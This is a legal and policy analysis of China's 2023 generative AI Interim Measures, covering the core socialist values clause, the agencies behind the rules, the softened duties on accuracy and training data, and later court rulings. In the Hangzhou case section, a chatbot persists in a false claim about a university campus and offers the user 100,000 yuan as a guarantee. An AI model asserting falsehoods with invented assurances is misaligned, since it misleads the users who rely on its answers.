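# The "core socialist values" clause in China's 2023 generative AI rules and the role of the Central Propaganda Department

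## Who made the rules: the Central Propaganda Department, the internet regulator and seven agencies

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), which date from 2023, are China's first binding rules specifically for chatbots, image generators and similar systems. They cover services that use such systems to produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation or person that offers the service, including through a programming interface. A company or university that builds a model and keeps it in-house falls outside the rules. Personal data, copyright, discrimination, labelling and complaints, all familiar from AI regulation elsewhere, take up much of the text. The first duty listed, in Article 4(1), is less familiar. This values clause obliges those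 who provide or use these services to uphold the core socialist values, and lists content that they may not generate.

The core socialist values are a fixed list of twelve. Hu Jintao (2012), in *Full text of Hu's report at 18th Party Congress*, called on the Communist Party to promote prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony, to uphold freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, and to advocate patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The General Office of the CPC Central Committee, in *关于培育和践行社会主义核心价值观的意见* (2013), a set of opinions on spreading the values, classed the first four as goals for the state, the next four as orientations for society, and the last four as standards for the individual citizen. Each value is a two-character word in Chinese, so the list has 24 characters.

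The Party wanted the core socialist values in legislation almost from the start. The 2013 *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View* (DigiChina, 2013) instructed officials to bring the values "into concrete legal provisions". They also asked for the values in online services and for stronger management of new network technology, almost nine years before ChatGPT. In a follow-up, the general offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, complained that some regulations and policies had no clear value orientation and were hard to apply. In March 2018 the legislature amended Article 24 of the constitution to say that the state "shall champion the core socialist values" (National People's Congress, *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, 2018). That May, Zhang (2018) reported in *New laws to apply socialist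 core values* that the Central Committee planned to work the values into the whole legal system within five to ten years. Beijing Review (2018) listed cyberspace governance among the areas for new laws.

Given that background, a values clause in a 2023 internet rule is close to routine. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, counts it among the "boilerplate content mandates". He notes that the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next, already required companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations". The clause also has a practical purpose, since a chatbot publishes text on a large scale. Zou and Zhang, academics in Sydney and Beijing, read the Interim Measures as mainly a response to risks in the content of information.

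Officials explained the rules to the press in a question-and-answer sheet, which survives as the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They gave three reasons for acting: an instruction from Xi Jinping to develop general AI while guarding against its risks, problems such as false information and bias, and the need to carry out existing laws. They mentioned the values only when they went through the duties one by one, and did not single out the clause. By 2023 almost any drafter of an internet rule would have included the values, so their presence is poor evidence that propaganda officials helped shape the text. The connections between the institutions are better evidence.

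### The Department and the regulator

The Central Propaganda Department, officially the Publicity Department in English, is the Party body in charge of ideology, media and publishing. It is not part of the government, but it does some of its work under government names, known in Chinese as "nameplates". Sinopsis' *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda* describes one of these, the State Council Information Office, which has been a nameplate of the Department since 2014. Department officials use that name when they speak to the press and run the government's system of spokespeople. They also grade other departments on how often they issue press releases, how they cope with sudden events and how well they shape public opinion.

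The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), grew out of the same apparatus. In May 2011 the government set up a State Internet Information Office to coordinate the many agencies policing websites and online news. It was part of the State Council Information Office, which then belonged to a separate Party office for external propaganda. The new office's first director was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The CAC has kept the 2011 name in Chinese and changed only its English name.

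In 2014 the Party leadership broke up the external propaganda office. Its internet section became the office of a new leading group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi, and the Department absorbed the rest. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised internet office, the CAC, to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. In 2018 the leading group became a permanent body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A State Council notice issued the same month described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC therefore signs regulations under its state name and serves as the office of Xi's commission under its Party name. Sinopsis suggests that the leadership moved internet policy out of the propaganda system proper because it had come to involve security agencies and other bodies with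 no propaganda role.

The CAC's remaining tie to the Central Propaganda Department is mostly through people. In 2022 DigiChina found that the CAC's website and Chinese media introduced its director, Zhuang Rongwen, first as a deputy head of the Department, then as head of the commission's office, and third as head of the CAC. The order was the same in December 2026, when the CAC's site reposted his essay *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* from the Party journal *Qiushi*. In it, Zhuang (2026) quotes Xi's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long unless it passes the test of the internet, and calls the Interim Measures the world's first legislation specifically on generative AI. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, interviewed by Kuo in *In a League of Its Own*, described CAC directors as heads of the Department by virtue of their office, but the title on the CAC's own page, "deputy head", is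 the safer description.

The CAC answers to a commission that Xi chairs, so this does not show that the Department commands it. In its early years, the CAC had friction with the propaganda side as well as cooperation. Writing for Australia's Lowy Institute when Zhuang took over in 2018, Smith and Logan described a young regulator that struggled to rein in better-resourced bodies, naming the Department first. The CAC has since become powerful in its own right, and in 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion.

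### What the Department signed and what it did not

The Central Propaganda Department did not sign the Interim Measures. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), opens with an order in the names of seven ministers and agency heads, none of whom signed for the Department. Neither the order nor the question-and-answer sheet mentions the Department as a drafter. The CAC also does not publish its internal structure, its budget or the formal statement of duties that Chinese agencies normally release, so the public record does not show who wrote the values clause.

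The missing signature is only limited evidence that the Department had little influence, because government ministries and agencies normally issue binding rules of this rank, and a Party department would not be an obvious signatory. The Department does sign policy guidance. In September 2021 it joined the CAC and seven other bodies in issuing guiding opinions on algorithms, a general plan for regulating online algorithms through 2024. It did not sign the binding rules on recommendation algorithms that followed in December 2021, or those on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) in November 2022. The table combines Sheehan's list of signatories for the earlier documents with the names on the 2023 order.

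| Body | Guiding opinions on algorithms (2021) | Recommendation algorithm rules (2021) | Deep synthesis rules (2022) | Interim Measures (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Central Propaganda Department | signed | – | – | – |
| National Development and Reform Commission | – | – | – | signed |
| Ministry of Education | signed | – | – | signed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | signed | – | – | signed |
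| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Ministry of Public Security | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| National Radio and Television Administration | signed | – | – | signed |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | signed | signed | – | – |
| Ministry of Culture and Tourism | signed | – | – | – |

The Department may also have a role under the Interim Measures through a body that did not sign them. Article 16 divides supervision among eight kinds of authority, each within its own remit. Seven match the signatories, and the eighth is the press and publication authorities. DigiChina notes that several state bodies have hung their nameplates at the Department since a reorganisation in 2018, but does not list them. The National Press and Publication Administration would be a natural candidate, because publishing is the Department's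 field. If it is one of them, the Department has supervisory powers over generative AI without having signed the rules. Article 2 also leaves some room for the authorities in charge of news publishing, film production and artistic creation to regulate generative AI on their own terms, because any separate state rules on its use in those fields prevail.

### Seven signatures

The CAC published the first version, the April draft, under its name alone. It released the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*. Chinese procedure normally calls for this 30-day period. The CAC approved a revised text at an internal meeting on 23 May. It dated the order 10 July and posted it online, as *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), on 13 July. Some accounts in English give 10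 July as the publication date. The rules took effect on 15 August.

Six other bodies had agreed by then. Two of them, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, had signed both earlier sets of binding rules. The industry ministry oversees the technology sector and supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank whose engineers and policy analysts have worked closely with the CAC on AI. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and it matters when a breach becomes a public-order offence or a crime, which Article 21 provides for. Creemers recalls that this ministry and the CAC fought for years over authority on data protection, and that the government passed few regulations on the subject during that time.

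The other four were new to binding AI rules of this kind. The National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planning agency, with an interest in the computing infrastructure and public data to be expanded under Article 6. The Ministry of Science and Technology had shaped China's early AI policy, including the 2017 national development plan, but had not taken part in the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Sheehan correctly expected it to return once regulators turned from online content to the training of models. The Ministry of Education is responsible for schools and universities, which build and use models. The National Radio and Television Administration regulates broadcasting, and many of the new services generate audio and video.

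Before the final Interim Measures came out, Sheehan used the earlier rules and the April draft to describe how such a list of agencies comes about. In his account, the CAC tries to bring its concerns to the Party's top bodies, and it drafts rules once the Central Committee has approved an issue for regulation. For instance, the first Party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes was a Central Committee outline of December 2020, and the binding rules came later. The CAC often borrows experts from think tanks attached to other ministries for the drafting. It adds the ministries as co-signatories when the text becomes final, which commits them to the result and gives the CAC more help with enforcement. Xi sets the direction but rarely deals with details, and Sheehan found no sign that he had personally managed the AI rules. The increase from one agency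 on the April draft to seven on the July rules is what one would expect from this account.

Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, read the longer list as a change in the balance of power. They think the CAC plays a less prominent role in the final version, while the work of promoting AI goes to other bodies, mainly the science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning commission. They link this change to Articles 3, 5 and 6, which favour business, and to comments on the draft from companies and legal experts.

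The signatures alone don't settle the question, because co-signatories also join at the end of the process in Sheehan's account. The identity of the new signatories is better evidence for Sun and Zeng's account. The planning commission and the science ministry had signed neither earlier set of binding rules, and both have reasons to want a larger AI industry. About seven weeks also passed between the CAC's approval and the date on the order, which left time for bargaining, although no public record shows what the agencies discussed. But the CAC's loss of prominence was clearly limited. It wrote the draft, approved the final text at its own meeting, and is responsible under Article 20 for having foreign services blocked when they break Chinese rules.

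The six co-signatories do little to dilute the CAC's position in regulating content. Only one of them, the broadcasting regulator, deals mainly with media content. Its head, Cao Shumin, who signed the order on its behalf, had become a deputy director of the CAC in January 2022.

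## What the core socialist values clause requires

The values clause changed a good deal between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. Both versions have a positive half, on the core socialist values, and a negative half, which lists banned content. The table below follows the Chinese wording in the law firm Zhong Lun's comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), and draws on Huang, Toner and colleagues' *Translation: Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the English of the draft.

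| Part of the clause | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the duty | generated content | providing and using the services |
| Verb for the values | must reflect (体现) | uphold (坚持) |
| Verb for the ban | may not contain (不得含有) | may not generate (不得生成) |
| State power | subverting state power, overturning the socialist system | inciting people to do either |
| National security | – | endangering national security and interests, harming the nation's image |
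| Unity | inciting separatism, undermining national unity | the same, plus undermining social stability |
| Terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred and discrimination | advocating them | the same |
| Violence and obscenity | included | included |
| False information | false information | false and harmful information |
| Closing words | content that may upset economic or social order | other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit |

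The English translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, omits the words "may not generate", which leaves the list of banned content without a prohibition. The prohibition is clear in the Chinese text.

### From "reflect" to "uphold"

The April draft would have required generated content to reflect the core socialist values. Taken literally, even a recipe or a bus timetable would have had to reflect patriotism, harmony or another of the twelve values. The final text instead requires the people who provide and use the service to uphold the values. A company can do this through its staff training, choice of data or filters, without each output having to reflect them.

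The new verb also brought the clause closer to earlier internet rules. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), use the same Chinese verb as the final clause in Article 6, which requires companies to uphold mainstream value orientations. They mention the core socialist values separately, in Article 1, as one of the purposes of the rules, and that mention was added after the August 2021 draft that DigiChina translated. The CAC's general provisions on online content, *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), only encourage people who make content to promote the values.

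The deep synthesis rules followed the same pattern. Article 1 of the January 2022 draft already included the values, as Creemers' *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions* (2022) shows, and the final *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) kept them there. Article 4 of the final rules requires services to uphold the correct political direction, guidance of public opinion and value orientation.

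Article 1 of the Interim Measures does not list the values among the rules' purposes, but Article 4 makes upholding them a duty. The final clause is therefore stronger in form than anything in the two earlier sets of AI rules, though it is softer than the April draft.

### Was the ban narrowed or widened?

There is a good case that the ban became narrower. The item on subversion now begins with "inciting", so it covers text that urges people to act, and a novel about a coup is easier to defend. "False and harmful" most naturally means both at once, which would exclude a chatbot's many harmless mistakes. The draft's ban on content that "may" upset economic or social order was the most open-ended item, because a true report of a bank run could fall under it. The 2021 and 2022 rules instead prohibit activities that upset economic and social order, without the "may".

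The new closing words matter most. In Chinese legislation, "laws" come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, and "administrative regulations" come from the State Council. Rules issued by the CAC and the ministries rank below both. Read strictly, the final clause lists examples of content that higher-ranking legislation already prohibits, and the CAC cannot add new prohibitions by itself. Zhong Lun describes the duties in the final rules as more restrained overall and reads the changes as encouragement for the industry.

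The argument that the ban became wider starts from three additions: national security and interests, the nation's image, and social stability. Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law, as it stood in 2023, already listed things that nobody may use a network to do. Its wording on incitement, separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred was almost identical to the final clause's. It also covered harm to national security, "honour" and interests, so the first addition was hardly new.

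Article 12 does not mention the nation's image. The wording on endangering national security and interests and harming the nation's image is identical to that in Article 6 of the 2022 deep synthesis rules, which are neither a law nor an administrative regulation. "Social stability" has an older source, the State Council's Internet Information Services Measures of 2000, but those measures ban rumours that undermine it, and the final values clause does not mention rumours.

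Part of the item that the drafters dropped still applies. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits fabricating or spreading false information that upsets economic or social order, and the closing words of the values clause bring that prohibition back in. The drafters removed only the part about content that merely might upset that order, whether true or false. A regulator could still reach some of that content by arguing that an answer undermines social stability.

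The extension to users changes less than it seems to, because the 2022 rules already prohibited "any organisation or individual" from using deep synthesis for banned purposes, and the Cybersecurity Law applies to everyone. The penalties in Article 21 of the Interim Measures apply only to providers. If a provider discovers that a user is using the service illegally, Article 14 requires it to act under the law and its user agreement, for instance by warning the user, limiting functions or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter.

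On the wording alone, the narrower reading is better, because the closing phrase covers the whole list. But the first person to apply the list is usually an employee of the provider, who simply treats "harming the nation's image" as one more thing to block because they have little to gain from arguing about what the State Council has prohibited.

The ban is also absolute as written. Other parts of Article 4, such as the one on discrimination, only require providers to take "effective measures". The ban on content has no such qualifier, so a single banned answer is a breach however good the filters were. No developer can promise that a language model will never produce such an answer, and Article 14 seems to be written with this in mind. It requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it.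 The draft allowed three months for retraining. The final text only requires prompt action, and Article 14 does not make a quick correction a defence.

### One question, both halves

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989. The chatbot replies that the army fired on civilians while clearing protesters from the area around Tiananmen Square, and that estimates of the death toll range from hundreds to thousands.

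A single answer cannot show whether a company has met the positive half of the clause, the duty to uphold core socialist values. Integrity, justice and democracy are among the twelve values and seem to favour a frank answer, but an official could cite harmony and patriotism against it. The list does not rank the values, and Article 22 defines only the technology, the provider and the user. The duty makes more sense as a standard for the service as a whole.

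The clause's prohibitions can be applied to a single answer, at least in principle. The reply does not incite anyone or advocate terrorism or ethnic hatred. The remaining prohibitions concern harm to the nation's image, threats to social stability, and false and harmful information. A censor could most easily cite the nation's image, since almost any account of a government killing its own citizens damages that government's image. The provider could fairly ask which law or administrative regulation prohibits a factual account of the event, but a company that needs the CAC's goodwill to stay in business is unlikely to press the question.

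A refusal to answer contains none of the listed prohibited content. The clause does not penalize withholding true information, so refusing is safest for the provider.

The result is clearer if a user asks a different historical question, such as whether a celebrated wartime martyr really died the way schoolbooks describe. The values clause does not mention martyrs, but the 2019 provisions on online content prohibit distorting, vilifying, desecrating or denying the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs, and a 2018 statute also protects them. The closing words of the values clause therefore cover the subject, and a reviewer can check a sceptical answer against a fairly specific prohibition.

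Officials have since given providers guidance on such questions beyond Article 4(1). A later Chinese standard for generative AI includes guidelines on answering questions about Chinese history and the political system, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated it.

### The provider as a producer of content

Article 9 gives a chatbot's provider the legal responsibility of a "producer of online information content" for what the chatbot writes. The term comes from the 2019 provisions, which define a producer as an organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes content online. Producers must not make illegal information, while platforms, which offer services for spreading content, must not spread it and must act when they find it. Article 9 prevents a chatbot company from arguing that it is more like a platform because each answer begins with a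 user's prompt.

The draft made the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated. The final text refers to the existing legal category and adds "in accordance with law", which may help a provider argue that its responsibility is no greater than that of other producers.

Article 9 of the 2023 rules treats chatbot providers as producers, which gives them further duties under the 2019 provisions. Article 6 of those provisions lists eleven kinds of illegal information, including some that the values clause does not name, such as gambling and the promotion of cults and superstition. Article 7 adds nine kinds of "undesirable" information, among them sensational headlines, celebrity scandals, vulgar content and improper comments on disasters. Producers must take measures to prevent undesirable information, which is a weaker duty than a ban.

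Under the 2019 provisions, which were not written with chatbots in mind, a platform that hosts illegal information is supposed to warn the producer, restrict the producer's account or close it. A chatbot with its own app has no host platform to do this. The Interim Measures leave punishment to the authorities, who apply the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those statutes contain no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The Interim Measures dropped the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

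Even so, a breach may have become more expensive. The Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 1 January 2026 increased the fines for violating cybersecurity obligations. If those fines apply to a provider, they do so without any change to the Interim Measures.

### The draft revision of July 2026

The values may soon have a formal place in the rules for all internet services. On 3 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) published a draft revision of the State Council's Internet Information Services Measures in *关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*. The measures have been in force since 2000, according to *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (Xinhua, 2026). The second public consultation on the revision closed on 2 August. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the State Council had adopted the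 text.

Article 3 of the draft requires those who provide or supervise internet information services to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and to take the core socialist values as their guide. Article 23 encourages content that promotes the values, and Article 24 lists nine groups of banned content. The values are therefore separate from the ban, and individual pieces of content do not have to reflect them. According to a summary by the business news outlet Yicai (2026), the draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI services, which covers labelling and prohibits companies from forcing people to use the services.

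For chatbots, Article 24 may be the more important change. The revised Measures would be an administrative regulation, so whatever they prohibit would count as prohibited content under Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures. The State Council could therefore extend the ban on what chatbots generate without any amendment to the Interim Measures. The draft list includes insults to soldiers and veterans, incitement to illegal assemblies, and "false or misleading" information that upsets economic and social order. Chatbot output is often misleading without being strictly false.

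### Censorship as a design requirement

A social media platform can delete a post after a user writes it, but the values clause requires a generative AI provider to block prohibited content before users see an answer. The provider must build the restriction into the model or the filters around it, which critics can reasonably call political censorship by design. Article 8 makes this requirement explicit for the labeling of training data, where the instructions given to workers must meet the requirements of the Interim Measures, including the values clause.

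Some items on the list are not political. CSET's translator's note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft national standard on the safety of generative AI, concludes that the standard focuses mainly on content the Party finds objectionable. Its examples range from pornography, hate speech and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many governments restrict some of the first three. The strongest objection is to the items that protect the state itself, which are also the vaguest. The Decoder's 2023 report on the final text, *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"*, found the rules milder for industry but still restrictive for the public, for political reasons.

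The official case begins with the influence of algorithms. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a Cyberspace Administration of China publication on the reasoning behind the 2021 rules, says that algorithms are everywhere. A second argument is that no algorithm is neutral. Su Hua, a co-founder of the video platform Kuaishou, said that an algorithm's values are those of the people behind it (quoted in China Electronics News, 2022). In the same article, the commentator Zheng Hao concluded that companies should give their algorithms the correct values and check them for ideological as well as ethical risks.

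Su is right, and the point applies to chatbots at least as well as to recommendation systems. Developers everywhere decide what their models should refuse, but it does not follow that the state should decide for all of them, or that they should protect the nation's image. Wan Xinrong of Sun Yat-sen University is more direct about the policy's purpose in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* (2024). Wan quotes Xi Jinping's call to steer algorithms with mainstream values and so improve the guidance of public opinion, and describes the policy as leadership, management and control over public discourse.

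Some of the Chinese public seems to have agreed with the policy. *Cyberspace Administration of China Lays Out Rules for Generative AI Content* (Koetse, 2023) reports wide support online for stricter control of AI when the April draft came out, along with worries that China would fall behind. Online comments are weak evidence, though, because the platforms that carry them must follow the same content rules.

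## How the duties on accuracy and training data were relaxed

The values clause bans illegal content no matter how hard a provider tried to comply. The April draft took the same approach to accuracy and to training data, the material from which a model learns. For both, the Interim Measures replaced this duty of result with a duty of effort. A doctor usually owes a duty of effort, so a patient who fails to recover has no claim if the treatment was competent. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong answer no longer proves by itself that the company breached its duty. A regulator or court also has to look at what the company did to prevent the error.

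### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

Article 4 of the April draft, translated as the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required generated content to be "true and accurate". Besides meeting that standard, providers had to take measures against false information. Article 4(5) of the final text requires only that providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its content more accurate and reliable.

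Taken literally, the draft's accuracy requirement would have applied to a short story or a picture of a dragon as much as to medical advice. The final rules avoid this problem by referring to the type of service, which also allows a regulator to expect more of a health app than of a story generator. Article 4(1) still covers false information that is also harmful, and a provider's efforts to prevent it are no defence.

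The change also had a technical reason. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* connects the softer wording to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns in its training data. If the data contain little about a subject, the model can give a false sentence as high a probability as a true one. Developers can make such errors rarer, for example by having the model look up documents before it answers, but they can't rule them out.

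### The campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied Article 4(5) in a case reported in the press in January 2026. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot on 29 June 2025 about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university did not have. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he gave it admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. 浙江法治报's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), which describes the institution as a vocational college in Yunnan, reports that he sued there on 25 July. He asked for 9,999 yuan.

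The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the offer of compensation was not binding because an AI system has no legal personality, the company had not used the chatbot to make such an offer, and a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

The court then had to choose a standard of liability. Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The court classified the chatbot as a service, partly because the Interim Measures use that word and partly because there are no workable quality standards for a general-purpose chatbot's answers. The ordinary rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code therefore applied, and the user had to show that the company was at fault. The judges added that strict liability could hold back the industry.

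In considering fault, the court said that a provider must strictly screen for content that the law prohibits, tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where the stakes are high, and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. The court found that the company had done enough, since it had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents before answering. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the court read Article 4(5) as a duty about conduct and saw no general legal requirement of absolute accuracy.

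Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented on the ruling in the January report by 浙江法治报. He argues that providers owe a duty of result on prohibited content, so a single illegal output establishes fault, but only a duty of effort on accuracy. His reading fits the wording of Article 4 well, though the court's own phrase for the duty on prohibited content, a duty of strict review, is a little weaker than a duty of result. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, sums up the courts' approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy".

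The duty of effort can still become more demanding. The court measured the company against current industry practice, so a provider that keeps its 2025 safeguards while its competitors improve theirs could fall below the standard. The court also said services in health care, counselling or emotional companionship must do more.

The case was easy, however. The user claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the facts, but he offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his decision. He would therefore have lost even if the company had been careless. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers point out that the harder question is what a provider owes when a hallucination causes real injury. The ruling also concerned compensation between private parties, so the CAC could still take a stricter view of Article 4(5) when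 it supervises a service.

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, adopted the same general rule in 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, known as the Opinions. They make fault the basis of liability unless a law expressly provides otherwise. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, but carry considerable practical authority.

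The Opinions give more protection to people a chatbot invents things about. According to China Youth Daily (2026), a provider is liable for the harm if generated content violates someone's personality rights, such as reputation or privacy, and the provider does not act promptly after that person complains. An article on the Supreme People's Court's website mentions the Hangzhou ruling alongside another hallucination case, in which a provider was liable after its system made up a criminal charge.

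Zhu Xiaofeng, of the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, argued in March 2026 that a company handling personal information should be presumed at fault when its AI generates false personal information, unless it can prove that it took care. This would be a sensible exception, because an outsider can rarely find out how a model was built or tested.

### Why web text could not meet the draft standard

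Article 7 of the draft required providers to be able to ensure that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 7(4) of the final text keeps the four qualities but only requires providers to take effective measures to increase them. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the draft's standard "effectively impossible" in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025).

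Part of the difficulty is the size of the training data. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a training dataset that includes 5.2 terabytes of curated Chinese web text. At three bytes per Chinese character, that is up to 1.7 trillion characters. Someone reading 500 characters a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 29,000 years to read that many. Software can remove spam and duplicates much faster, but it can only estimate whether a page is reliable.

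More time would solve only part of the problem, because much of what people write is neither true nor false. The web contains novels, jokes, prayers and arguments about football, as well as news reports that were accurate when published but are now out of date. The four qualities can also conflict. A more diverse collection includes more forum posts and eccentric opinions, which usually makes it less accurate. A model trained only on verified statements would learn little about rumours or how people talk. It could still combine true statements into a false one, so even perfect data would not have guaranteed compliance with the draft's rule on output.

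Under the final text, a provider can comply by choosing better sources, filtering them and keeping records of what it did. Technical standards later set numerical requirements for some of this, including a limit on how much harmful material a sample of the data may contain.

### What stayed strict in Article 7

The words "effective measures" appear only in the item on data quality. Three other requirements have no such qualifier.

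Providers must use data and foundation models (large general models on which others build their own products) from lawful sources. The draft mentioned only the sources of data, so the final text is wider here. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model now has to consider where that model came from.

Providers must also not infringe intellectual property rights. The rule is strict, but Chinese law does not settle whether training a model on copyrighted works without permission is infringement. Li Jian, a senior judge on the Supreme People's Court, told China Youth Daily that opinions had differed widely on this question, and the Opinions leave it open. But they require a developer that denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data and training process, so a company that cannot say where its data came from would be in a weak position.

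The Hangzhou Internet Court has found a platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement, and a higher court upheld the decision, Hogan Lovells reports. The platform let users create and share models that generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It was liable because it had not taken reasonable care, so fault mattered even though Article 7 does not mention it. The case concerned models made by users, so it gives little indication of how courts would treat a company's own training data.

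The third requirement is that a provider have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Nobody could obtain consent from everyone named on the web. Under the Opinions, however, courts will generally not find an infringement if a developer trains on lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. Consent is still necessary where the use would significantly affect someone's rights. According to Zhao, what counts as reasonable depends on factors including the purpose of the processing, how sensitive the information is and what uses the person could have expected.

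### A state-backed supply of data

Article 6, which was not in the draft, promises public platforms for training data. One result is the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a collection of text for training models. Version 4.0 came out on 15 September 2026 and contains 120 gigabytes, according to *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), a *People's Daily* report carried by 网易. The Cyber Security Association of China produced it with the national internet emergency centre, under the guidance of the CAC in its Party capacity. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) lists Baidu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu among the contributors. Developers can download the data or request them after registering and verifying their identity.

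The organisers describe the data as high-quality, trustworthy and strictly processed. A provider that uses the corpus would have a good argument that it had taken an "effective measure" under Article 7(4). But the corpus is only about 2 percent of the size of the Chinese web text in CCI4.0, a separate dataset with a similar name, so it can improve a training set but can't replace web text. The internet regulator's guidance suggests that "trustworthy" covers political acceptability as well as factual accuracy, although neither report describes the selection criteria.

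The government has a wider reason to supply data. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for just 1.3 percent of web content worldwide, and that there is a plan to build national AI datasets by 2028. On 8 June 2026 the government released the final version of a separate policy, the *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which focuses on data for particular industries, including data for robots.

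### The other changes

The drafters also relaxed or removed several other duties.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | research, development and use covered (Article 2) | excluded unless the public in mainland China receives a service (Article 2) |
| Preventing repeated violations | retraining or similar steps within three months (Article 15) | prompt correction, no fixed deadline (Article 14) |
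| Users' real names | required (Article 9) | requirement dropped |
| Profiling users from what they type | banned (Article 11) | ban dropped |
| Fine set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | removed (Article 21) |
| Promotion of AI | one short article (Article 3) | Articles 3, 5 and 6 |

The exclusion in Article 2 is probably the most valuable of these changes to developers. A laboratory can train and test a model, and a bank can give its staff a chatbot for internal work, without complying with the Interim Measures. A company that opens its model to the public loses the exclusion and becomes a provider, so the rules on training in Article 7 apply to it.

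Meeting the three-month deadline would have been expensive. The China Project notes that companies would have had to retrain models outside their normal development cycles and keep supporting old ones, which would have been especially hard for open-source developers.

Other legislation limits the effect of some deletions. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, suggest in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023) that the real-name rule was dropped because people mostly use these services to chat rather than publish, and because companies offering a programming interface may be unable to check who the final users are. They add that other internet rules may still require real names. The Personal Information Protection Law also still applies to profiling, although providers have more freedom to use what people type to improve their models.

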